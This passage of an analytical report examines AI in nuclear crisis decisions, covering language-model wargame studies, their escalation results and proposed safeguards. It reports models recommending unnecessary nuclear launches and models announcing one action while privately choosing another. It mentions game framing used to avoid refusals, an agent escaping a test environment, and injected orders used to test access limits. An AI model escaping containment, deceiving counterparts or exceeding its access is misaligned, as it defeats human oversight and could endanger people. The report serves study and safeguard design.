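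Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the cyber exploit more powerful than a real one would probably be. Earlier studies had found that cyber operations rarely affect crises, and the researchers wanted to see whether even an extreme capability would matter. This was a sensible way to test for an effect, but the size of the effect is a poor forecast of what a real exploit would do. To keep the situation the same for every team, they also gave teams no live opponent and did not let the first crisis change the second. As a result, players never saw an adversary respond to their decisions, although feedback between two countries is one of the main ways AI might make a crisis worse.

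Their players also added their own assumptions. In the severe crisis, about 30 percent of teams that had not been given an exploit against the neighbour's nuclear command included one in their plans anyway. In a game about AI, players who had used commercial language models might make similar assumptions based on that experience, and a team without an AI adviser might assume it had one. Researchers would need to record what the briefing said and also ask players what they believed the tools could do.

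An AI opponent could restore some of the missing feedback and make games easier to repeat. In June 2026, defence attachés played out a NATO crisis in the Arctic against an AI-modelled adversary. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) reports that AI adversaries can behave too rationally and be too little influenced by leaders' psychology, a regime's interests or political volatility. If the simulated adversary never panics, a game may make human restraint look safer than it would be against a frightened government.

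DefenceTalk's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* summarises an earlier wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems to signal resolve. Whether these effects would appear in another game may depend on how fast its rules let machines act and whether opponents can see a change in autonomy settings. Varying those rules is a better test than choosing a single set that seems realistic.

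### Secrecy and realism

Researchers outside government do not know which AI tools a president's advisers will have, what those tools will display, or how often they will be wrong. Rautenbach presents this as a reason to use wargames, which can explore decisions about systems that are secret or do not yet exist. Designers can give teams different versions of a tool and see which features affect their decisions. This works best for general questions, such as whether showing the separate sensor readings helps people catch a false alarm, but it cannot reveal a dangerous combination of programs that only officials know about.

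Officials could use their own software and procedures, but other researchers would then struggle to check the results. Proud Prophet, for example, used real war plans and real decision-makers, and the public still cannot read its findings more than 40 years later. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Midway to Milliseconds* describes US defence wargaming as siloed and inaccessible, with too few trained specialists. It calls on Congress to fund a separate joint centre for crisis simulation. Such a centre could run the same randomised game twice, once with officials using classified tools and once with outsiders using invented ones. If a combination of functions had a similar effect in both, officials could publish that comparison without describing the tools, and researchers would have more reason to trust the public version.

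## Simulations in which language models make the decisions

In a growing number of wargame studies, a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text to produce text, takes the place of the human players. These studies produce thousands of decisions at low cost, and software could play three million games, far more than researchers could recruit people for. The studies also show that changing a game's goals, rules or wording can make a model that rarely chose nuclear weapons choose them almost every time.

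### From role prompt to escalation score

A simulation starts with a role prompt, which specifies the country or leader the model plays, that side's goals and what has happened so far. The model picks an action, usually from a fixed menu. The program works out the consequences, adds them to the record and sends the updated record back to the model for the next turn. This record is the model's only information about earlier turns. Researchers then score each action, giving more violent ones higher numbers.

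Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, built a game that later researchers have reused. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, describe how it works. Eight copies of one model played eight invented countries, each with its own history and objectives. Over 14 simulated days, each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. At the end of each day, a language model summarised the state of the world, and every country received the summary in its prompt the next day. Actions were scored for escalation, with de-escalating actions scoring as low as −2 and a nuclear attack scoring 60.

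*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a preprint from King's College London, describes a game with only two players, each leading a nuclear power, but with more elaborate turns. Each turn, a model assesses the situation and its opponent, forecasts the opponent's next move, announces an intention, and privately chooses an action, which may differ from the announcement. Both sides move at once. The prompt lists what the opponent announced and did in the last five turns. A nuclear action that went far beyond the announcement stays in the record for longer, with a weight that falls by about 15 percent per turn.

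Payne's menu has 30 actions, with values from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models see only the descriptions, not the numbers. The side that acts more forcefully gains territory, and a lead of five points wins outright. Each action at the nuclear level has a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more violent, and only the side that took the action learns that this was an accident.

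In one game with a 20-turn limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was losing to Google's Gemini 3 Flash. On turn 18, GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional attack. On turn 19 it chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described in its stated reasoning as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule escalated them to all-out nuclear war. Gemini had forecast a conventional offensive, partly because GPT-5.2 had so often done less than it announced.

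### The studies of 2024

Rivera and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2, all from 2023 or earlier. Each model played ten times from each of three openings (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack), for a total of 150 simulations. All five models escalated early, none de-escalated over the course of a game, and the simulated countries tended to build up their arms. A few games ended in nuclear use. The researchers found no pattern that would have predicted a sudden escalation.

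GPT-4-Base escalated the most. It was the only model that had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and further training rewards the kinds of answers they prefer. This suggests that RLHF restrains escalation, although one model is weak evidence.

In the same year, *Human vs. Machine* compared models with national security experts in a US–China crisis game. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed. The game had no nuclear options, so it provides no direct evidence about launch decisions. Developers have since replaced the models used in both studies.

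### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Payne ran 21 games in early 2026 between GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played itself once. In nine games, Payne told the models only that play would stop after 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline won. The games lasted 329 turns in total, and the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning.

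The table shows how often each model reached a given level, as a share of the games it played.

| Model | 450 or above (tactical nuclear use) | 850 or above (strategic nuclear threat) | 1,000 (all-out nuclear war) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the tactical level in 20 of the 21 games, which is the source of the widely reported 95 percent figure. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times through the accident rule after choosing a lesser nuclear action. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the menu. When one side took an action at the tactical level or above, the other de-escalated only 14 percent of the time by one of Payne's counts and 18 percent by the other.

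Press and policy accounts have misdescribed these numbers. AI Frontiers wrote that the models reached for the nuclear trigger 95 percent "of the time", but the figure is a share of games, not of turns, and an average game had about 16 turns. Jacobs's TechSpot news report, *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, presents the accidents that occurred in 86 percent of games as actions the models chose, but they came from the program's random draw.

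Even when read correctly, the 95 percent figure may overstate nuclear use. It counts every action scored at 450 or more, including a threat against cities (850) and preparations for a strike (950). A game in which one side jumped straight to such a threat would count as tactical use even if no weapon went off. An accident could also turn a threat scored at 350 into a strike.

The rules and some of the prompts give the models reasons to escalate. A concession loses territory unless the other side concedes at least as much. A strategic threat is worth far less territory until someone has used a nuclear weapon, so the first use makes later threats more valuable. One prompt tells both sides that the enemy is about to launch and that "success requires decisive nuclear action", and another warns that allies will defect if the leader backs down. Payne finds it "puzzling" that the models never made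 even a symbolic concession, but these rules and prompts make that less surprising.

GPT-5.2 changed most between open-ended games and games with a deadline. It reached the tactical level in 17 percent of the open-ended games and in all of the deadline games. Payne suggests that RLHF gives the model a high threshold for escalation, which a deadline can overcome. However, the deadline scenarios had different stories, several of which threatened the country's survival, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of deadline and story. Playing the same scenario with and without a deadline would separate them.

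### 380,560 answers to nuclear questions

In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, gave eight models single questions instead of games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios on four subjects: escalation in a crisis, arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons, and stopping another state from acquiring them. The researchers turned these scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing which real country faced the decision and adding sentences about the danger. Each model answered every prompt five times.

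In each of the 76 escalation scenarios, each model recommended one of five courses: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, use of conventional force, a nuclear threat, or nuclear use. The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 to 23 percent for Zhipu's GLM-4.7, whose nuclear answers were nearly all threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended both no escalation (58 percent) and nuclear use (1.9 percent) more often than any other model. An average escalation score would obscure that combination, and rare extreme answers matter most in decisions about nuclear launch.

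The same model often gave different answers to the same question. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and at least four agreed on 67 percent. The researchers introduced some of this variation deliberately, by setting the "temperature", which controls how much randomness enters the choice of words, at 1 and shuffling the order of the options each time. But an official who uses a chatbot with similar settings would face the same variation. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, someone who asks five times has a 67 percent chance of seeing that recommendation at least once.

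The advice also varied by country, with seven of the eight models choosing nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. This could reflect a stereotype or a sound reading of North Korea's position, and Jensen and colleagues say they cannot tell which from their design. The added sentences, which said that the country's survival was at stake and raised a nuclear strike as a possible response, led three models to choose nuclear options more often.

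On questions about escalation, 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models gave significantly different answers, but no pair differed significantly on whether a state should acquire nuclear weapons. A buyer therefore could not infer how two models would compare in a crisis from their answers on proliferation policy.

### Changing the language of the prompt

Touchent (2026), *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, most clearly demonstrates sensitivity to wording. It put the same prompt to nine models in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. Each model advised a country called Alpha in the last round of a contest over a resource. Alpha had nuclear weapons ready, and its rival had none. A launch would destroy the rival and guarantee victory with no retaliation. The prompt told the model that its leaders expected it to win and did not mention civilians or morality.

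Touchent varied Alpha's need to launch. In one version Alpha would lose unless it launched, in another the two sides were level, and in the third Alpha was about to win anyway. Each model answered 30 times in each language for each version. The table gives the share of runs in the third version in which the model recommended an unnecessary launch.

| Model | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
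|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 85% | 68% | 82% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |
| Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 87–100% | 97–100% | 97–100% |

The paper's title suggests asking in Japanese, but French and Portuguese made Gemini 3.1 Pro launch every time. When the two sides were evenly matched, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English but launched in 30 percent of runs in Portuguese. Changing the language could therefore make a model more likely to launch as well as less likely.

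Touchent ran a second experiment to find the cause. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the third version again, in English or Japanese, with an instruction to write all its reasoning in one of the two languages. With an English prompt, launches fell from 93 percent when the reasoning was in English to 37 percent when it was in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, they fell from 80 to 7 percent. The language of the reasoning therefore had more effect than the language of the prompt. A poor translation cannot explain the drop from 93 to 37 percent, because both groups received the same English text.

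The instruction itself had a large effect. When the English prompt included one extra sentence telling the model to reason in English, which it presumably did anyway, the share of runs with launches rose from 40 to 93 percent.

In English, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs where its reasoning contained moral words such as "civilians", and in 11 of the 17 where it contained none. Touchent suggests that the word "nuclear" is more strongly associated with human suffering in Japanese texts, and that a model reasoning in Japanese draws on these associations. This is plausible but unproven, because nobody outside the companies can inspect the training texts and no model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki.

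GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies. It recommended a launch in 93 to 100 percent of Touchent's runs, but in the benchmark it recommended nuclear use in at most 1.9 percent of its escalation answers. Payne's deadline games averaged 11 turns. At 1.9 percent per turn, a game of that length would involve nuclear use about 19 percent of the time, but GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in every deadline game. So there is no general rate at which GPT-5.2 chooses nuclear weapons, because each figure describes its behavior in one particular game.

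### Whether simple changes make a model safer

Elbaum and Panter tried to use this sensitivity to reduce escalation. They ran the neutral version of Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a small 2024 model with little safety training, reasoning that a method that worked on it would probably work on better-trained models. In some runs they lowered the temperature. In others they added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800, either summarising research on escalation or telling the model to write private thoughts before acting. They ran each setting ten times.

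| Setting | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1 | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Instruction to think about balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

The summary of research reduced the score by only 8 percent. Models instructed to think about de-escalation took no nuclear actions, but the ten original games had included only about six, which may all have come from one or two games. Every version of the game still escalated over the 14 days. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

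The results give some support to using such instructions as one precaution among several, but they are stronger evidence that the models' behaviour is unstable. If fewer than 50 words can halve the escalation score, a different 50 words could presumably raise it, and the person writing the prompt may not know which effect their wording will have. In Touchent's study, one sentence about reasoning more than doubled Claude Sonnet 4.6's launches. Instructions to think had opposite effects in the two studies, so the method has to be tested again for each model and task.

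A lower escalation score also does not necessarily mean better advice. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that their game does not measure whether the countries achieved their objectives, so a model that always recommended doing nothing would score very well. A low temperature makes a model's answers more repeatable, which is useful for testing, but if the most probable answer is wrong, the model will give it more consistently.

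### The dispute over what the games measure

Payne's results led to headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI, and in April 2026 the website War on the Rocks published a critique, Panda and Reddie (2026), *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. They describe Payne's work as thoughtful and direct most of their criticism at how other people have used it. They argue that treating a game between language models as a wargame is a category error, because wargames exist to study human judgment. Organisers learn from how players argue, which intelligence they discount and what they say in the discussion afterwards. They write that games between models provide data on the models.

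They also think the escalation was predictable. Language models learn from the available writing on nuclear strategy, most of which deals with threats, resolve and deterrence, and much less with how to end a war after a limited nuclear exchange. A model trained on these texts would have far more examples of reasoning towards escalation than away from it. Panda and Reddie also read Payne as suggesting that RLHF produces the escalation. His hypothesis is closer to the opposite, that RLHF produces restraint that gives way under pressure.

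Two wargame designers replied on the same site in September with *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026). They report a game in which models led Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with a long-standing border dispute. The models set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. They avoided war, although there were nuclear demonstrations. When the designers gave Red additional tactical nuclear weapons, the models again avoided war, this time without any demonstrations. Then the designers gave Red an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were used.

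League and Dawson propose that escalation comes from the game's objectives, not the models' dispositions. They add that they ran each version only a few times and cannot tell which differences from Payne's design mattered.

The other studies suggest that neither objectives nor training texts explain the models' behaviour alone. In Touchent's unnecessary-launch version, with the same instruction to win, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English and GPT-5.2 always did, so the objective cannot be the whole cause. Training texts cannot be the whole cause either, because Red and Blue had the same training before and after the designers changed Red's goal. Testing several models with and without an explicit goal, in otherwise identical scenarios, would show how the two causes combine.

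Payne had taken a middle position before the critique appeared. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), his summary for general readers, he says he wanted to learn what the models did and why. In the paper itself, he calls simulation a powerful tool for strategic analysis, but only if researchers check it against known patterns of human reasoning. Panda and Reddie agree that such work can reveal something about models, but they disagree with him about how much it could ever reveal about people.

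### Fiction, menus and stakes

Most of these games are openly fictional, which affects what models will do. Touchent framed the decision as a move in an academic game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The launch rates therefore describe behaviour inside a game. A real question from an intelligence officer would not look like a game, and the model might refuse, give more cautious advice, or treat the request as routine analysis. The benchmark improves on this by using real countries, but its scenarios are still invented and the models still have to answer by choosing a letter.

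Roles can also shape behaviour that looks like a model's character. Payne calls Gemini a "madman" that used unpredictability as a tactic. But the prompt for one of the two leaders describes him as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures, and Claude also wrote about "my unpredictable reputation" when it played him. Payne answers that each model played both leaders and kept its distinctive pattern. That is a good reason to believe the models differ, but the quotations are weak evidence of any one model's character.

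A fixed menu of options makes models' answers easy to count but leaves out much of what governments do. The benchmark's five escalation options include no offer to negotiate, so a model that would have proposed one has to choose something else. Jensen and colleagues recommend checking whether the options exclude answers that models would otherwise give. Letting models write their own moves avoids this problem, but researchers then have to judge how escalatory each move is, and their judgments can vary.

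A model has nothing to lose, and Tong Zhao of Princeton University, whom Jacobs quotes, suggests that the problem may go beyond the absence of fear, because models may not understand stakes as people do. This is a serious objection to using models as substitutes for leaders, but less so to testing a model as an adviser, because a model that advised a real president would also have nothing at stake.

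A model's written reasoning is also uncertain evidence of why it acts. Payne had each model write its assessment before choosing an action, so the model could not simply use the text to justify a decision it had already made. Even so, in the open-ended games GPT-5.2 repeatedly wrote that its position was worsening and then did little about it.

### Testing a model before adoption

The evidence best supports using simulations to test a particular model before an agency adopts it. Such tests study the model itself, so Panda and Reddie's objection does not apply. Simulations have already found faults that would matter to an agency, such as advice that changes with the language or country, or when a question is repeated.

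The results apply only to the versions that researchers tested.

| Study | Models, with release dates |
|---|---|
| Elbaum and Panter | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 (May 2024) |
| Payne | Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025); GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) |
| Jensen and colleagues | Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-235B (April 2025); ERNIE 4.5 (June 2025); Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025); DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2 (December 2025); Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) |
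| Touchent | Qwen3-Max (September 2025); Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025); GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3.2 (December 2025); Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) |

None of these models is newer than February 2026, and developers have released several generations since. Whether the newer models escalate more or less is unknown. Older results are a poor guide to them, even when the models come from the same company. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came out in the same month but behaved very differently when the two sides in Touchent's game were level. Opus never launched in English-language runs, while Sonnet launched in 93 percent of runs.

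Model rankings may not carry over between tests either. In Payne's games, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the tactical level more often than GPT-5.2, but in Touchent's, newer Claude models were the most restrained and GPT-5.2 was among the least restrained. An agency would therefore need to test the exact version it plans to use, with its own prompts, documents, settings and languages, and repeat the test after each update. It would also need to vary the time pressure, as Payne recommends, because a model that looks restrained under one condition may not be under another.

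A failed test is more informative than a passed one. A model that recommends an unnecessary launch in 12 of 30 runs has a fault that somebody must explain. But even if no such recommendation appears in 30 runs, the true rate could still be almost 10 percent, and the model might behave differently with a different prompt, such as one in Portuguese.

### Exploring many scenarios cheaply

Payne argues that models could play thousands of games and help researchers examine deterrence, alliances or the spread of nuclear weapons at a lower cost than any human study could. League and Dawson see a related advantage, because human games have many variables that designers cannot control, including players' backgrounds and moods, and covering them all would take more games than even a well-funded programme could run.

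The evidence supports using these simulations to generate ideas that people then check. A simulation might reveal an unexpected route to escalation, and analysts can judge whether the route makes sense without assuming that a government would take it, but the simulation cannot show how likely the route is. More runs give a more precise estimate of what one model does in one game, but they don't correct a bias in the model or the rules. Comparing several models helps only partly, because language models tend to share errors.

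Models may be most useful for designing games that people will play. Designers could have a model play a draft hundreds of times to find ambiguous instructions, options nobody would choose, or rules that accidentally reward escalation. A few trial runs of Payne's game might have shown that the models never used the concessions, and he could then have added a version in which a concession brought some benefit. League and Dawson's runs suggest that an explicit objective can decide the outcome, so designers have reason to vary the objective when people play. Panda and Reddie also think AI tools could help draw out information from human players, as long as the tools do not replace them.

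### Predicting human leaders

Little evidence supports using models to predict what leaders would do. *Human vs. Machine* compared models directly with experts and found that the models could be more aggressive. Experts are also imperfect substitutes for a president, so even a model that imitated them perfectly would predict a president's decisions with an unknown error. Payne notes that no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, but the models in his games treated tactical nuclear use as an ordinary option.

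He is also cautious about that contrast, because the record contains only crises that ended without nuclear use, and the human taboo might be weaker under pressures that leaders have not yet faced. That possibility doesn't make the models better predictors, and nobody has the data to find out how good they are. Researchers could check them against decisions that people have made, such as those in past crises or experimental wargames, provided the models had not already read the accounts in training. A good match there would still not show whether the models can predict a decision to launch.

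Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, argues that a model that could mirror human decisions in a wargame would still fail to capture how strange people are. Average behaviour may also be a poor guide to a nuclear crisis, which depends on one or two particular leaders and the people around them.

### What a test of a model as adviser would need

In the benchmark and in Touchent's game, models gave advice that nobody received, and in the games run by Payne and by Rivera and colleagues, they played the leaders. In practice, models are more likely to advise people who make the decisions. Elbaum and Panter imagine a staff officer at the US military's European command who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. The officer would edit the answer, colleagues would argue about it, and a commander might see two of the model's five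 options. For this reason, League and Dawson argue that wargames should give AI systems the role they have in real decisions.

A test would therefore put human teams through the same crisis and randomly give them a model adviser, a human adviser or neither. Some teams should receive the same fixed advice in every game, whether it comes from the model or the person, so that researchers can separate the effect of the advice from the effect of believing that a machine wrote it. Other teams should use the model live, because its answer can change when someone asks again and fixed advice would hide this. A team divided over whether to threaten a nuclear strike could keep asking until the model agreed with one side.

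The advice also has to be wrong some of the time, sometimes recommending too much force and sometimes too little. If the model always recommends too much, researchers cannot tell whether players who reject its advice are showing good judgment or a general distrust of AI. The test should include cases in which the model correctly advises restraint while the human staff are alarmed. It should also include tasks that come before a recommendation, such as summarising intelligence or drafting the list of options, where players may not think of the model as an adviser.

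Researchers would also need to record every question players typed, every answer they received, and the options the team discussed and dropped. They could then see whether a model narrowed the discussion even in games that ended peacefully. If both sides had AI advisers, researchers could also test a concern of James Johnson of the University of Aberdeen, quoted by Jacobs, that AI systems could amplify each other's responses. Because people would still make every decision, such a game would show whether they dampen or pass on the escalation that models produce when they play each other.

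## Guardrails and other preventive measures

Whether people reduce a machine's error or pass it on depends partly on their equipment and procedures. For example, engineers can leave two systems unconnected, and governments can give a president more time to decide. Each measure stops only some failures and can itself fail, so officials need a way to test it before they rely on it.

### Separating warning software from launch authority

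Kimball proposes keeping AI programs used in early warning physically disconnected from the equipment that sends launch orders. With no cable or radio link between the two, a person would have to relay the information. A fault or an intruder in the warning system could then mislead people but could not send an order. Kimball also wants automated "firebreaks" in command systems to block any step towards nuclear use that a person has not approved.

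Inspectors can test the separation by tracing every connection and then trying to send a harmless command from the warning side. They would have to repeat the test after maintenance, because a technician's temporary link can reconnect the two systems. Kimball notes that the Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems, and warns that misconfigured conventional software could then lead to accidental nuclear use.

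Separating AI from launch systems does not protect against a false warning that people believe. Orvia's president would still have heard that there were three signs of an attack even if the software had had no link to any missile. For this reason, an article on War on the Rocks argues that preventing AI from taking control of nuclear weapons does little to reduce the real risk of an unintended launch. Separation is still worthwhile because it rules out the only way a launch could happen without anyone having a chance to object.

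### Confirmation from a source without AI

When several programs make the same error, only a source that works differently can expose it, so the confirming evidence has to reach the officer without passing through the AI, for example as an unprocessed radar plot read by a trained operator. In *Technological Complexity and Risk Reduction*, a report for the European Leadership Network, Bianco and Paul (2024) suggest that several AIs will need to cross-check one another because of deception at machine speed. However, Kim and colleagues found that language models often make the same mistakes, so a second AI is a poor substitute for a separate radar reading.

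If leaders require both warning channels to confirm an attack, they will lack confirmation in some real attacks. In a hypothetical case, the AI channel detects 99 percent of real attacks and the older channel detects 95 percent. If their misses are independent, both channels will detect the same attack only about 94 percent of the time (0.99 × 0.95), and leaders will lack confirmation in about 6 of every 100 real attacks. A state whose forces can survive a first strike can accept this risk because it can retaliate after the first detonations. A state that expects to lose its forces will be tempted to drop the requirement in a crisis, when a false warning is most dangerous.

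Exercise organisers can feed a false attack into the AI channel, leave the other channel clean, and record how many officers notice the disagreement and hold the warning back. They should do this every year or so, since this safeguard can decay without anyone deciding to remove it. Operators who seldom read raw plots lose the skill, and an agency short of money may retire the older equipment because it almost always agrees with the AI.

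### Labels on AI-generated assessments

The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) says that decision-makers must, at a minimum, know when AI has generated an assessment. A useful label would stay attached to each claim as text moves between documents, and would give the model's version, the sources it used and the name of the person who checked the result. A label that said only "AI-assisted" would not distinguish a corrected spelling from an invented troop movement. With fuller labels, Orvia's staff could have seen that the report of fuelling came from one unchecked machine summary, and that the forecast of an attack relied on the same summary.

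Evaluators can test labels by planting a few false claims in an exercise's machine summaries and checking for them in the final briefing. They would count how many still had their labels and time how long a reader needed to trace each claim to the original message. Editors may drop the labels to save space. If almost every sentence has a label, readers will stop noticing them. If only some offices use labels, readers will assume that an unlabelled claim comes from a person.

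The distrust players showed in the exercise by Wehsener and colleagues suggests that labels can also make people too sceptical. The study also describes a "liar's dividend" for an attacker who poisons the data, because leaders who suspect tampering may not know what to believe and so be unable to decide. A label might lead an officer to dismiss a program's correct finding that a sensor is faulty. Researchers could measure how often this happens by giving teams the same mixture of true and false claims, with and without labels, and comparing how many true and how many false claims they reject.

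### Displayed uncertainty and the right to challenge

The Thule computer displayed its uncertainty as a 99.9 percent probability of attack, but the number was worthless. Even a well-built program has trouble producing a single meaningful probability. If *p* is the chance of a real attack on a given day, *d* the share of attacks the program detects and *f* its daily false alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

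Suppose a hypothetical warning program detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, only about 1 percent of its alarms are real. In a severe crisis, when the chance of attack is one in 1,000, about 91 percent are real. The program is equally accurate in both cases, and the difference comes from an assumption about the adversary's intentions, which software cannot reliably measure and a president may want to dispute. A display should show the strength of the sensor evidence separately from the assumed chance of attack. It should also list the intelligence reports behind that assumption, so that an officer does not count the same report twice.

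Evaluators can check the probabilities a program displays by collecting all the cases it rated at, say, 70 percent and seeing whether the event happened in about 70 percent of them. They can do this for space launches and missile tests, which are common, but they have no nuclear missile attacks to check against. The displayed probability of such an attack, which matters most, will therefore remain unverified.

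Officers also need a way to act on their doubts. The European Leadership Network wants decision-makers to be able to challenge the assumptions and confidence levels in an AI assessment. One procedure would let the duty officer hold a warning, without having to prove that the software is wrong, while a second person examines the sensor readings. Drills can test this with convincing false warnings. In Orvia's drills, by contrast, the officer passed each one by confirming a warning when the indicators agreed. A right to challenge is useless if officers expect to be punished for a delay, or if the check takes longer than the time left.

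### Limits on what AI agents can reach

An AI agent can open files, run other programs and send messages, so its errors can spread without anyone copying them. An agency can restrict each agent to the data and functions its task requires. The restriction is more dependable if a separate system enforces it, because it then holds even if the agent ignores its instructions. A report published by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, which regulates civil reactors, similarly states that monitors must limit AI systems to keep them safe. The European Leadership Network argued for layered firebreaks around AI tools, citing the July 2026 breach in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and accessed outside infrastructure.

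Testers can check an agent's access limits by ordering it to fetch forbidden data, or by hiding such an order in a document it will process. In daily use, staff are likely to loosen these limits gradually by granting exceptions to save time. An agent can also do harm within its limits. For example, an agent that may only read logistics data and write a daily summary can still distort an attack assessment if somebody adds that summary to the assessment's inputs.

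### Logs, staged attacks and retesting

A log of each model's version, inputs and outputs, and of what people did with them, helps investigators learn why a false warning was not caught sooner and whether the same fault exists elsewhere. It does not help an officer at the moment of decision. Reviewers can test the log by trying to reproduce an old assessment from it. They need the original model to do this, so the agency also has to keep old versions in case the supplier replaces them.

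In adversarial testing, testers look for weaknesses before an enemy exploits them, for example by doctoring a photograph to see whether a program classifies it as a missile launcher. But they find only the attacks they think of, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation report warns that testing can miss unusual cases in a poorly behaved model.

Every update to a model can change behaviour that earlier tests covered, so the tests have to be repeated. Ruling out an error rate above one in 1,000, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 3,000 cases without an error. If the supplier updated its model every month, evaluators would have to run about 36,000 cases a year. Some of these should be new each time, because a supplier that has seen the cases can adjust the model to pass them. A report by civil nuclear regulators, quoted by the trade publication MeriTalk, calls the pace of AI development "somewhat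 antithetical" to the nuclear industry's slow and methodical way of making changes. A military agency could accept fewer updates, but it would then run software with known security flaws for longer.

### Fail-safe reviews

Fail-safe reviews examine the connections between systems, which tests of single tools leave out. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) defines them as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews meant to make nuclear "and related systems" as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Including "related systems" allows reviewers to follow an intelligence summary from an office outside NC3 into the warning centre. In Orvia, a review might have found that the forecasting and image programs had been trained on the same simulations.

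The United States carried out a review of this kind in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. Bianco and Paul wrote in July 2024 that another was under way.

NTI says AI may invalidate assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. It wants every country with nuclear weapons to conduct new reviews informed by AI. These would cover uses well outside the launch chain, since NTI says AI already supports intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting. NTI also says that the people who build advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand the models. A review team would need both kinds of specialist and enough time for them to learn each other's vocabulary. The European Leadership Network adds that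 reviewers should check whether anyone could corrupt data or outputs, whether responsibility is clearly assigned, and whether people can still interrupt automated processes.

A good review would also look for places where AI could make a mistaken launch less likely. In a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) list improved confidence in warnings among the opportunities of commercial technology, and new pathways to nuclear use among its risks. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes possible gains in nuclear safety, planning and maintenance, provided that people still exercise their own judgment in critical decisions.

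Officials can test a review team by giving it a replica of part of the network with a hidden dependency, such as one data source that feeds two supposedly separate warnings, and checking whether the team finds the dependency. A review is likely to fail if its mandate covers only the systems formally counted as part of NC3, or if the reviewers answer to the officials whose programmes they are judging. Its findings also go out of date as soon as somebody connects a new tool, so the ELN wants states to repeat the reviews.

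### Longer decision time

De-alerting means lowering the readiness of nuclear forces so that a launch takes longer, for example by storing warheads away from their missiles. If crews need six hours to prepare a missile, a president cannot launch it in response to a warning of impact in 20 minutes. A false warning then cannot cause an immediate launch, even if many programs repeat it and officers trust them completely. De-alerting therefore also protects against unforeseen faults. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) proposes steps that include moving away from postures that call for prompt nuclear retaliation.

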